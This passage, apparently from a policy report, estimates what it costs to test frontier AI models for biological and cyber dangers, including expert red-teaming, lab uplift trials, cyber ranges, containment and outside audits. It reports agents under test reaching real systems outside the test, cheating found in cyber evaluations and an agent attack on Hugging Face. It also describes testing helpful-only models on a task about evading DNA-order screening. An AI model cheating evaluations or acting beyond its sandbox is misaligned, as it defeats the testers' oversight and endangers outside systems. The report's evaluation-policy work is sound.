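Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has a larger human baseline for a task that involves analysing and designing RNA sequences. It has tested 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and told them to spend no more than two to three hours each. If they kept to that limit, the baseline took at most 114 to 171 hours of their time. But Dyno has been collecting these results since 2018, and a tester who started from nothing a month before a model's release would struggle to find 57 comparable people.

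Question sets also become less useful as models improve. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. A low score on such a test helps rule out danger if the elicitation was good, but a high score doesn't show that the model could help someone succeed in a laboratory.

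Writing harder questions eventually stops working, because experts can't supply the correct answers once a model surpasses their knowledge. Donoughe proposes asking models to predict the results of new experiments, which then provide the correct answers. This removes the limit on difficulty but adds laboratory work to the process of writing a test. It also can't measure the value of a new idea or research direction, which may take years to become clear.

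### Expert red-teaming

The next step is to let specialists question the model freely. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April for its test. Three of its staff with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model, or roughly one working day each. SecureBio already had its question sets and automated tasks, so it could run them in a week, much less than the Code's 20 business days.

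The model's refusals limited what these experts could learn. It declined many requests even with OpenAI's external content filter turned off, and two of the three experts had trouble finding the limits of its knowledge in their own fields. OpenAI supplied a helpful-only version of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task about evading the safety checks that companies run on DNA orders. The version with safeguards refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a new record.

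Anthropic's helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic suspects it had worse scientific judgement than the final model. Testers may therefore need to compare the two versions, which takes more expert time.

Small panels can also disagree sharply. Anthropic asked its experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave a median rating of 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Replacing one person on a panel of three could easily change the conclusion.

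Neither Anthropic's account of this work nor SecureBio's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests includes fees. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour per expert, SecureBio's 22 hours would cost $4,400, and Anthropic's 16-hour exercise would cost $32,000 if each of the five biologists worked with one language-model expert. These estimates leave out graders, recruitment, exercise design and keeping specialists on staff between tests. Even at several times the assumed rate, the experts' hours would cost less than the $200,000 maximum token bill for a large hacking test. For red-teaming, finding the right people in the short time before a release is probably a bigger obstacle than paying them.

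### What clearance and classified information add

Some of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answer is secret. Governments hold unpublished knowledge of past weapons programmes, including which approaches failed. A tester with a security clearance may recognise that a model has produced a secret method, or that a plausible plan repeats a known failure. This is useful even when someone misusing the model has no access to secrets, because that person could act on a dangerous answer whether or not an uncleared expert would have recognised the danger.

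Clearance slows the work and narrows the pool of testers. Testers may have to use approved rooms and computers, and the developer must then arrange access to the model there. They may also be unable to tell the developer's uncleared staff exactly which answer was dangerous, which makes the problem harder to fix. Developers can get this kind of help from governments. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists biological red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

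Even unclassified tests can involve secrecy. SecureBio keeps some of its material private because the most realistic questions could help someone who wants to cause harm. This makes it harder for outsiders to check how good the test is, although SecureBio can share the material privately with auditors.

### From planning exercises to the laboratory

None of these tests shows whether a model helps a person do the work. In the cheapest kind of uplift study, people write a plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with either basic internet resources alone or help from a Claude model without safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.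 None of the other six developers in the institute's comparison had reported a similar trial.

A laboratory study also tests whether people can carry out a plan. Most early studies were small, and Hong and colleagues describe previous hands-on studies as having ten or fewer participants, lasting a short time, or both. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, recruited staff of the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. It warns that these studies are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run.

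Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet without AI tools. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory equipped for moderate-risk biological work. Their tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus and used a harmless one. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no technical help.

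The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI were also more likely to complete 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

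The researchers also combined results across the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is the better estimate of the average effect because it draws on many more successes than the nine in the main comparison. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval still includes no benefit. If a law set its threshold at a doubling of a novice's chances, this trial couldn't show with confidence whether the models were above or below it.

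### The price of one uncertain answer

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR's essay, whose author helped to run it. That works out to about $12,400 per participant, though the essay gives no breakdown. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of roughly 22,600 hours. Four people also spent more than a year setting up and running the study, which included designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants. The essay argues that a shortage of talented staff, especially people who can run the operation, limits such trials more than money does.

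The trial's results were uncertain mainly because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the specialists and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard formula shows how many people a clearer answer would need. The number in each group is

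n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.84. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, n would be about 250, so the trial would need about 500 people. At $12,400 each, that would cost $6.2 million. The true figure would probably be lower, because METR's essay says that most of the costs are fixed.

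Getting a separate result for each model requires a separate group of participants for each. Testing three models against one control group with the same sensitivity would take about 1,000 people. The essay also says that including another model is straightforward once participants are in place, but this is true only of the logistics.

Even a well-funded trial is hard to run fast enough to keep up with new releases. Four new frontier models launched while this trial was running, according to METR's essay. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The results came out in February 2026, the same month as the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and by April SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5. A developer that waited for a trial of its own model would have to delay the release by many months.

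The trial also wasn't a worst-case test, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Many participants may have been poor at getting help from the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 3% of what AISI allowed for one attempt at a hacking task. The comparison is rough, because an agent's token count includes resent text, but it suggests that a determined misuser could use a model much more. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so extra use alone may not help a novice who can't recognise a wrong answer.

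Despite these limits, the trial influenced forecasts of biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that these forecasts moved much closer together once respondents had seen the results and each other's predictions. To keep such evidence useful for longer, SecureBio suggests that researchers could identify where a model's bad advice caused participants to fail, then use cheap tests to check whether newer models give better advice. Nobody yet knows how well those tests would predict success in a laboratory.

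### How many testers are there?

Few organisations appear to do this work. Ben Mueller of SecureBio writes, in his post with Donoughe, that all the frontier laboratories and all the major government AI agencies work with SecureBio's AI team. A SecureBio speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* calls it one of the few organisations in the field. These are SecureBio's own descriptions, but the same names also recur in Anthropic's system card. SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science helped to develop Anthropic's long virology tasks, and Frontier Design Group ran the crop-disease exercise. Deloitte gained much of its expertise by acquiring the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2024.

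Active Site, the research organisation RAND, Los Alamos and CAISI bring the total to about eight organisations, which do different jobs. The number of qualified individuals is harder to establish. Signature Science took part in a RAND study that interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, but the interviewees came from cybersecurity, education and labour research as well as biosecurity, and the study wasn't a census.

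A small pool of specialists could still handle short tests. If ten companies each released two models a year and each model needed a week of SecureBio's time, testing would take 20 weeks a year, although several releases might fall in the same month. Relying on one organisation also means that a mistake in its tests could affect every developer's results at once.

Laboratory trials for every model would need far more people than this pool has. METR's essay instead proposes shared trials about every six months to check whether the cheaper tests are still reliable. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year. Two trials a year at the price of the first would cost $3.8 million, or $380,000 per company if ten companies split the cost. METR's proposal assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem.

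Funders have shared the cost of testing before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says the Forum supported the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and funded the laboratory trial with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. The announcement doesn't say how much either funder paid.

Developers can also avoid some of this work by applying safeguards without establishing whether a model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It treats the model as having that ability and applies the corresponding protections. For models that don't advance the frontier, it may skip uplift trials when the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic still had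 to use specialists to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed its next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, and it concluded that the model had not.

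## What does it take to run offensive cyber tests and contain them?

Software can score most cyber tests, so experts work mainly on building realistic targets. Since the summer of 2026, testers have also had to spend more on containment, which means keeping the agent's actions inside the test.

### From single challenges to simulated networks

The simplest cyber tests are single challenges, such as the capture-the-flag tasks that AISI used to study token budgets. A security specialist writes each task, hides a string for the model to find, and checks that the intended solution works. Grading then takes almost no work, but writing enough tasks is slow. AISI said in November 2024 that its test suites had taken thousands of hours of staff time, though these also cover chemistry, biology and other risks.

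A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a long attack, moving from one machine to the next. Building one takes network engineers, people who have attacked company networks, and people who know how companies defend them. The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI with Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate Windows systems for its corporate, management and research work. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

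AISI's earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, was a weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted weakness, so a model has to find an unintended one. The goal is to recover a stored form of one administrator's password, so a program can check the final result, but working out how a model got there takes a specialist. The score alone would not have shown, for example, that a router error had let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI intended. Another reason to read the record of each run is cheating, which AISI said in July 2026 it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

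Building a range probably costs far more than the tokens that models use to attack it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the finished range in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 per run, and that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, at a median of $429. Multiplying those medians by the number of runs gives less than $7,000. Five engineers working for five months at an assumed $20,000 a month each would cost $500,000, more than 70 times as much. AISI's team may have been smaller or larger, and the estimate leaves out hardware, any fee for SpecterOps and the NCSC's time.

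### The price of an unpublished vulnerability

In a still harder test, a model must find and exploit a serious, unpublished flaw in real software. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. If the flaw were published, a model might succeed by using a description from its training data. Testers need vulnerability researchers to find or verify the flaw, and engineers to set up a working copy of the software. A program can then check whether an attack on that flaw works, but an expert has to decide whether any other flaw the model reports is real.

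Unpublished software vulnerabilities are expensive to buy for tests. Chris Canal, chief executive of the independent evaluator EquiStamp, said in July 2026 that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, built on serious unpublished vulnerabilities. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he estimated that each would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone had built a test around them. This is one evaluator's estimate, and the price surely varies with the software.

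Testers can sometimes find their own unpublished vulnerabilities. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, was making its tests more realistic when the tests turned up three in two programs, Soft Serve and QuickJS (Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*). As models get better at finding vulnerabilities, the price of new ones for testing may fall. But these three are now public and patched, so they no longer work as secret test material. Keeping a flaw secret preserves the test but leaves the software's users exposed.

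Planting new flaws in private copies of real software avoids this problem, since nobody outside the test runs those copies. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and a specialist still has to write it. One frontier developer suggested to Canal that its model could use the open internet to find new vulnerabilities. That would save the purchase price but make the test much harder to contain.

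### Why testers have to keep buying

A test loses much of its value when the answers leak. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI, discussing a new chemistry test in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, says governments need tests that no model has seen because models overfit to widely shared ones, learning the test instead of the skill. Keeping a test private only partly solves this, because an evaluator who reaches a model through its developer's servers sends the tasks to the developer and has to trust the developer not to train on them.

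Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved the range the first time AISI used it.

A solved range can still be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, so the range separates older models from newer ones. It also shows differences in speed, since the median time for a solution fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator whose capability threshold lies below Zero Energy's difficulty might not need a harder range. But the EU's Code also requires a tier that the model has not reached. To show that a model falls short of that tier, a developer needs a test that the model can fail, so a range that it solves every time is not enough.

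If keeping up takes two new ranges a year, they would cost $1 million a year at the staff costs assumed above. Reusing parts of the old range would reduce that cost. Mathur reports that AISI plans to update Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

### What containment costs

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents under test had acted on real systems outside the test. AISI found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, but no evidence that they caused harm.

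AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute stopped the affected tests on 28 July, within about an hour of discovering the problem. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, 65 days after the first stop, that these changes were in place and most testing could resume. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes with help from the NCSC, and AISI described the work as a first phase. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by 12 October the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security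 breach incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic restarted external cyber tests of its unreleased models about a month after pausing them.

Ten engineers at the same assumed $20,000 a month each would cost about $430,000 over 65 days. This illustrative figure is close to the estimated cost of building Zero Energy, but the spending would produce no new test results.

Reviewing past tests adds to the cost. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. At 15 minutes per run, a review by people alone would take about 35,000 hours, or nearly 20 years of full-time work for one person. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, with experts checking what it flags. AISI used this combination on its 122 runs.

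Live monitoring is a continuing expense. Before the incident, AISI relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm only after the agent had acted. Watching tests live takes a long time because agents work for hours or days. The two Astra models' 23 successful runs on Zero Energy lasted roughly 650 hours in total, estimated from each model's median time. Having one person watch each run at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $65,000, about ten times the cost of the tokens. Staff can watch several runs at once or rely more on automatic monitors, but testers then have to build those monitors and check that they catch real problems.

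Three US agencies set out similar measures on 16 October in voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the guidance recommends single-use machines where possible, a strict list of permitted network destinations, and a monitored gateway for any traffic that must leave the test. The guidance also advises operators to attack their own controls before relying on them and, after an incident, to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. These measures don't guarantee containment. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter controls help but don't change the basic difficulty of confining something much smarter than the people who built its controls.

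### Realism against isolation

AISI gave its agents internet access because a test without it may underestimate what a real attacker, who can download tools and look up documentation, could do with the model. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access.

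If a model succeeds without internet access, the result is still good evidence of its ability. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and both Astra models solved it. Access could only have made their task easier. A failure in isolation is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked only a tool that any attacker could download. Testers could therefore start every model in a sealed environment and consider internet access only for those that fail, which would reduce the number of risky runs. However, the runs with internet access matter most to a developer who wants to show that its model is below a threshold.

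Local copies of common tools and documentation are a reasonable compromise, but someone has to choose and update them, and any tool or document left out widens the elicitation gap. A simulated internet would be more realistic but cost more.

Instructions create a similar problem. AISI notes that it had not told the agents to stay off real systems or avoid deceiving people. Adding such rules is sensible, but someone misusing the model would not add them, so scores from tests that include them may understate what the model can do.

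The way testers build a range can also overstate what a model could do against a real network. Help Net Security reports that AISI turned off one set of Windows protections in Zero Energy because they worked badly on its nested virtual machines (simulated computers running inside other simulated computers). The range also had no security team to notice the attack and respond. A real network with those protections and a capable team might have been harder to break into.

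### When a deadline falls during a pause

AISI stopped its tests five days before the EU began enforcing the AI Act, and the Commission sent its first requests for information while the riskiest tests were still on hold. AISI doesn't enforce the EU's law, but a developer or an independent evaluator could face a similar pause shortly before a legal deadline. Demand for cyber testing was also growing in the US. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework.

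AISI's 65-day pause included about 46 UK working days, more than twice the Code's usual minimum of 20. If the model hasn't been released, the developer can postpone the launch, which may be expensive but doesn't break any rule. The delay is harder to handle if the model is already on the market, because a pause that long would take up more than a third of the six months the Code usually allows between reports.

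The US guidance says organisations should restart tests only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Leaders who face a fine or a delayed product have a reason to be satisfied too early. A regulator could reduce that pressure by extending the deadline during a documented pause. Because a developer could then prolong a pause to avoid an unwelcome result, the regulator would need to attach a condition, such as treating the model as having crossed the threshold until testing resumes.

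### Who can build a safe range, and can others use it?

Few testers have all the necessary skills in-house. AISI has roughly 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It still had outside help with the Zero Energy range, which contained a router error anyway. A smaller evaluator would probably do better to rent a range than build one.

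Irregular says several leading developers already share its testing platform. If ten companies split the $500,000 estimated for a range, each would pay $50,000, but they would also share its faults. SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosed incidents to one underlying problem in a single test scenario. According to the commentary, evaluators should record each run's configuration so that they can tell each customer which results a newly discovered fault affects. This seems like much less work than searching through 141,000 runs.

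Testers can share software and methods more freely than the tasks. AISI has published parts of its testing software in an open-source Engineering Playbook. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July. AISI also wants to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, though its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. With these resources, a newcomer doesn't have to design everything from scratch but still needs engineers to install and maintain the system.

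Publishing a complete range would let future models train on the solution. The owner can avoid this by hosting the range and letting others connect their models to it. The developer must then give an outsider's system access to an unreleased model, often with its safeguards off. A paper by the defence think tank RUSI (2026), which drew on 39 experts, maps the risks of different kinds of outside access and proposes ways to reduce them. For a shared range, those precautions would add to the cost of containing the agent.

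## What is the whole bill for one model?

The most detailed public estimate of a developer's testing costs comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. The memo dates from December 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and estimates the cost of meeting the duties in a draft by the European Parliament. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the final Act presumes systemic risk, its figures add up to about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. At 10²⁶ operations, the cost rises to about €1.4 million, but the share falls to 0.07% because the investment rises much faster.

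Internal testing of the smaller model costs €362,500, which covers three months of San Francisco salaries for two red-teamers at about €425,000 a year each and three operations and legal staff at €200,000 each. Each tenfold increase in training computation lengthens this work by a third. Documentation and quality management add a flat €360,000, a figure from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for high-risk AI systems.

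Outside testing costs another €101,162. The memo's estimate includes ten expert-days at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in flat fees, and a month's work by 1.5 of the developer's staff, which comes to about €92,000 per evaluation. The memo multiplies this by 1.1 to cover the one model in ten expected to fail and need a second evaluation. For a model at 10²⁶ operations, the estimate rises to €410,201, based on three months of testing and a 90% chance of failing the first time.

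These figures are a poor guide to the cost of worst-case elicitation today. The internal figure covers only salaries and excludes the red-teaming that the memo assumes developers already do. The memo also leaves out the cost of computing for the tests, and it predates tests in which agents work for hours or days. The percentages look small partly because the memo counts the full purchase price of the chips as investment in one model, although a developer can reuse them to train the next one.

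### What later figures add

More recent estimates come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which defines four levels of assurance for outside audits and prices them "with very high uncertainty". An audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, lasts from a few weeks to a few months, and takes the company's statements largely on trust. It would find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not those that require sophisticated elicitation, so it wouldn't satisfy a worst-case rule. At the next level, which costs $1 million or more, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and can repeat the company's capability tests. The two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year, and the paper says neither is feasible yet. All these prices also cover matters other than elicitation, such as information security.

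Miles Brundage, who led that work, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank. AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune (2026). That works out to about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. This figure is only a rough guide to what a tester costs, because AVERI studies auditing but doesn't sell audits.

Staff numbers in recent agreements between developers and evaluators imply similar costs. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At AVERI's cost per person, those two person-years would cost about $930,000, close to the price of a second-level audit. Anthropic has given six METR researchers access similar to its own staff's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level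 access*, and a full year of their time would cost about $2.8 million at the same rate. METR's *Updates* describes a shorter job, a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system by two people, which would cost about $54,000. However, Apollo's project and the monitoring test concern models that act against their developers, and testing what a misuser could do requires different specialists.

Evaluators' budgets leave out much of the computing they use. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile of METR, gives its annual expenses as $8.2 million, but METR also uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 of tokens METR used to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Evaluators' budgets are also growing quickly. METR (2025) said its whole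 capabilities programme could use about $5 million in 2026, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for all its work.

### A budget, line by line

Adding the costs of tokens, biology tests and cyber tests to these figures gives a rough budget for one model. In the low case, a developer does a short test and rents or reuses what it can. In the middle case, it makes a serious three-month effort. In the high case, it runs its own laboratory trial and tries to match a well-funded attacker. The totals are illustrative sums of published figures and assumptions, not any developer's accounts.

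All three cases put staff costs at $40,000 per person per month, slightly more than AVERI's figure. The low case has three people working for one month, which is about the Code's 20 business days. The middle case uses The Future Society's team of five for three months, and the high case assumes ten people for six months.

In the low case, the inference budget covers a hacking test with a small token limit for most tasks and a large one for only ten. In the middle case, the developer makes 1,000 attempts with up to 50 million tokens each on both the helpful-only model and the final one, at $4 per million tokens. In the high case, the developer pays $16 per million tokens and adds 25 attempts at week-long tasks, with a billion tokens each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found that costs on one coding benchmark ranged from $0.08 to $32 per task, depending on the model and scaffold. A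 tester who wants a predictable bill can set the limit in dollars instead of tokens, as *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did for cyber agents.

The fine-tuning figures are the least certain because they depend entirely on assumptions about how much training a misuser would do. At $2.50 per chip-hour, using 100 chips for 200 hours costs $50,000, and using 1,000 chips for 400 hours costs $1 million. The low case includes no fine-tuning.

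All three cases include about $40,000 in fees for a small expert panel and a planning exercise in biology. The middle case adds a question set that costs as much as the Virology Capabilities Test and one-tenth of the cost of two laboratory trials a year. The high case instead includes the full $6.2 million cost of a 500-person trial and $2.9 million for a question set as expensive as LAB-Bench.

For cyber material, the low case includes a tenth of the estimated $500,000 cost of a cyber range, and the middle case includes all of it. That estimate assumed engineers at $20,000 a month. The high case doubles the engineers' cost to match the staff line and adds ten unpublished vulnerabilities at $100,000 each.

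Containment in the low case takes one month of an engineer's time, on top of the rented platform's controls. The middle case includes the cost of an overhaul like AISI's and of people to watch the longest runs. In the high case, the overhaul's engineers cost twice as much, and the amount of watching is assumed to be ten times greater. Outside evaluators cost $300,000 in the low case and $1 million in the middle case, both figures from Brundage and colleagues, and an assumed $2 million in the high case.

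The table shows the results in thousands of dollars. "Yearly" costs cover things a developer can use for every model it tests that year.

| Line | Paid | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Per model | 120 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Inference | Per model | 30 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Per model | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Biology experts and own trial | Per model | 40 | 40 | 6,240 |
| Containment: monitoring | Per model | 40 | 65 | 650 |
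| Outside evaluators | Per model | 300 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Biology question sets and shared trials | Yearly | 0 | 780 | 2,900 |
| Cyber ranges and vulnerabilities | Yearly | 50 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Containment: secure environment | Yearly | 0 | 430 | 860 |
| Total for one model in a year | | 580 | 3,865 | 20,050 |

Most of the money is spent on people. Outside evaluators account for about half of the low budget and a quarter of the middle one, while biology accounts for almost half of the high one. Inference is at most about a tenth of each budget, but it could cost up to $16 million and become the largest expense if all 1,000 attempts were at week-long tasks.

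The low case probably would not count as worst-case elicitation, because it has no fine-tuning and its outside audit would miss abilities that are hard to draw out. Complying with a worst-case rule would therefore probably cost closer to the middle case's $3.9 million, which is more than three times what The Future Society expected testing to cost for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

Even the high case leaves out some costs, such as staff time spent on documentation and the evaluators' own security. METR (2026) describes a sustained attack on its systems in May by hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models. The largest omission may be the revenue a developer loses when it postpones a launch to finish testing.

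### How often the bill comes

A developer that tests n models a year pays V + F/n per model, where V is the cost of each test and F is the fixed yearly cost. In the middle case, V is $2.2 million and F is $1.7 million. The developer then pays $3.9 million per model if it tests one a year, $3.0 million if it tests two and $2.6 million if it tests four. Its annual bill still rises with each model, reaching $10.3 million for four.

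This assumes question sets and ranges last a year, which is a guess. A secure environment should last longer with maintenance. Sharing reduces F further. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large evaluations, for use by others, including at least one government unit.

Updates between releases add to V. The Code lets a company keep the parts of an assessment that are still sound, so an update should cost less than a full test. If it costs a quarter as much, or about $540,000, a developer with two new models and two updates a year would pay about $7.1 million a year. Outside reviewers already return often to the same developer. METR, for example, lists six pieces of work on Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring between March and early November 2026.

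METR argues for assessing a company periodically instead of each model at launch. Its report on four developers in early 2026 took this approach. In the middle case, replacing four outside audits a year with one would cut the annual bill by $3 million, or nearly a third. But METR makes this argument about models that might act against their developers. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a model released a month after the audit could be much better at hacking than any the auditors saw.

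### Compared with the cost of building the model

The Future Society estimated that a model at the Act's 10²⁵ threshold takes an investment of about €234 million. At the memo's exchange rate of roughly $1.08 per euro, testing would cost 1.5% of that in the middle case and 8% in the high case. At 10²⁶ operations, the shares fall to 0.2% and 0.9%. These comparisons use 2023 hardware prices and count the full price of the chips. A developer that rents its chips could spend far less on a model, so testing would be a larger share of the investment.

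The largest developers can afford the testing. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Testing four models in the middle case would use about 5% of one year's amount. These developers also already have some of the staff and chips, so a legal duty would add less to their costs than the table suggests.

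Smaller developers would find the bill harder to pay, because it depends on what the model might be able to do and hardly at all on the size of the company. A hacking test needs the same cyber range and number of attempts whoever built the model. A developer with a total budget of $10 million for its model would need almost 40% more to pay for the middle case, before the model had earned anything. It would also have fewer models to spread the yearly costs over.

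### Will AI agents make testing cheaper?

Since people account for much of the bill, automation could in principle reduce it a great deal. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks for about 3% of what a human would cost, on tasks long enough that the models succeed half the time. But someone has to check which half succeeded. If a is the cost of an agent's attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the chance of success, the expected cost of a finished task is

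(a + v) ÷ p.

Suppose an agent's attempt at a task costs 3% as much as human work, checking it costs another 20%, and half of attempts succeed. A finished task then costs 46% as much as human work, assuming that the checks catch every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. If agents did half of the staff work in the middle case on these terms, the developer would save about $160,000, or 4% of the total.

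According to METR's report, agents do well where progress is easy to check, as in finding vulnerabilities, but much worse at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. They may therefore make cyber ranges cheaper to build before they can work out what a determined misuser would try. The Decoder describes another METR study, of a public contest to train a small language model faster. People spent about 16 hours on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that failed, and six AI models made only small contributions. Elicitation involves similar trial and error, so agents may struggle with it.

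Software can save tokens as well as staff time. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the early steps of a run whether the agent will succeed, then stops the run. On three benchmarks, it used far fewer tokens while largely preserving each agent's score. But halving inference spending would cut the middle budget by only 5%. A predictor trained on older agents could also stop a stronger model before it recovers from a mistake.

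Outside evaluators' work and laboratory trials are harder to automate. Agents can't replace a trial's participants, and an outside audit is useful partly because the auditor doesn't rely on the developer's tools. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and shared infrastructure to reduce audit costs over time, but they warn that higher spending on computing as the stakes rise may cancel out the savings.

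## Can smaller developers pay for it?

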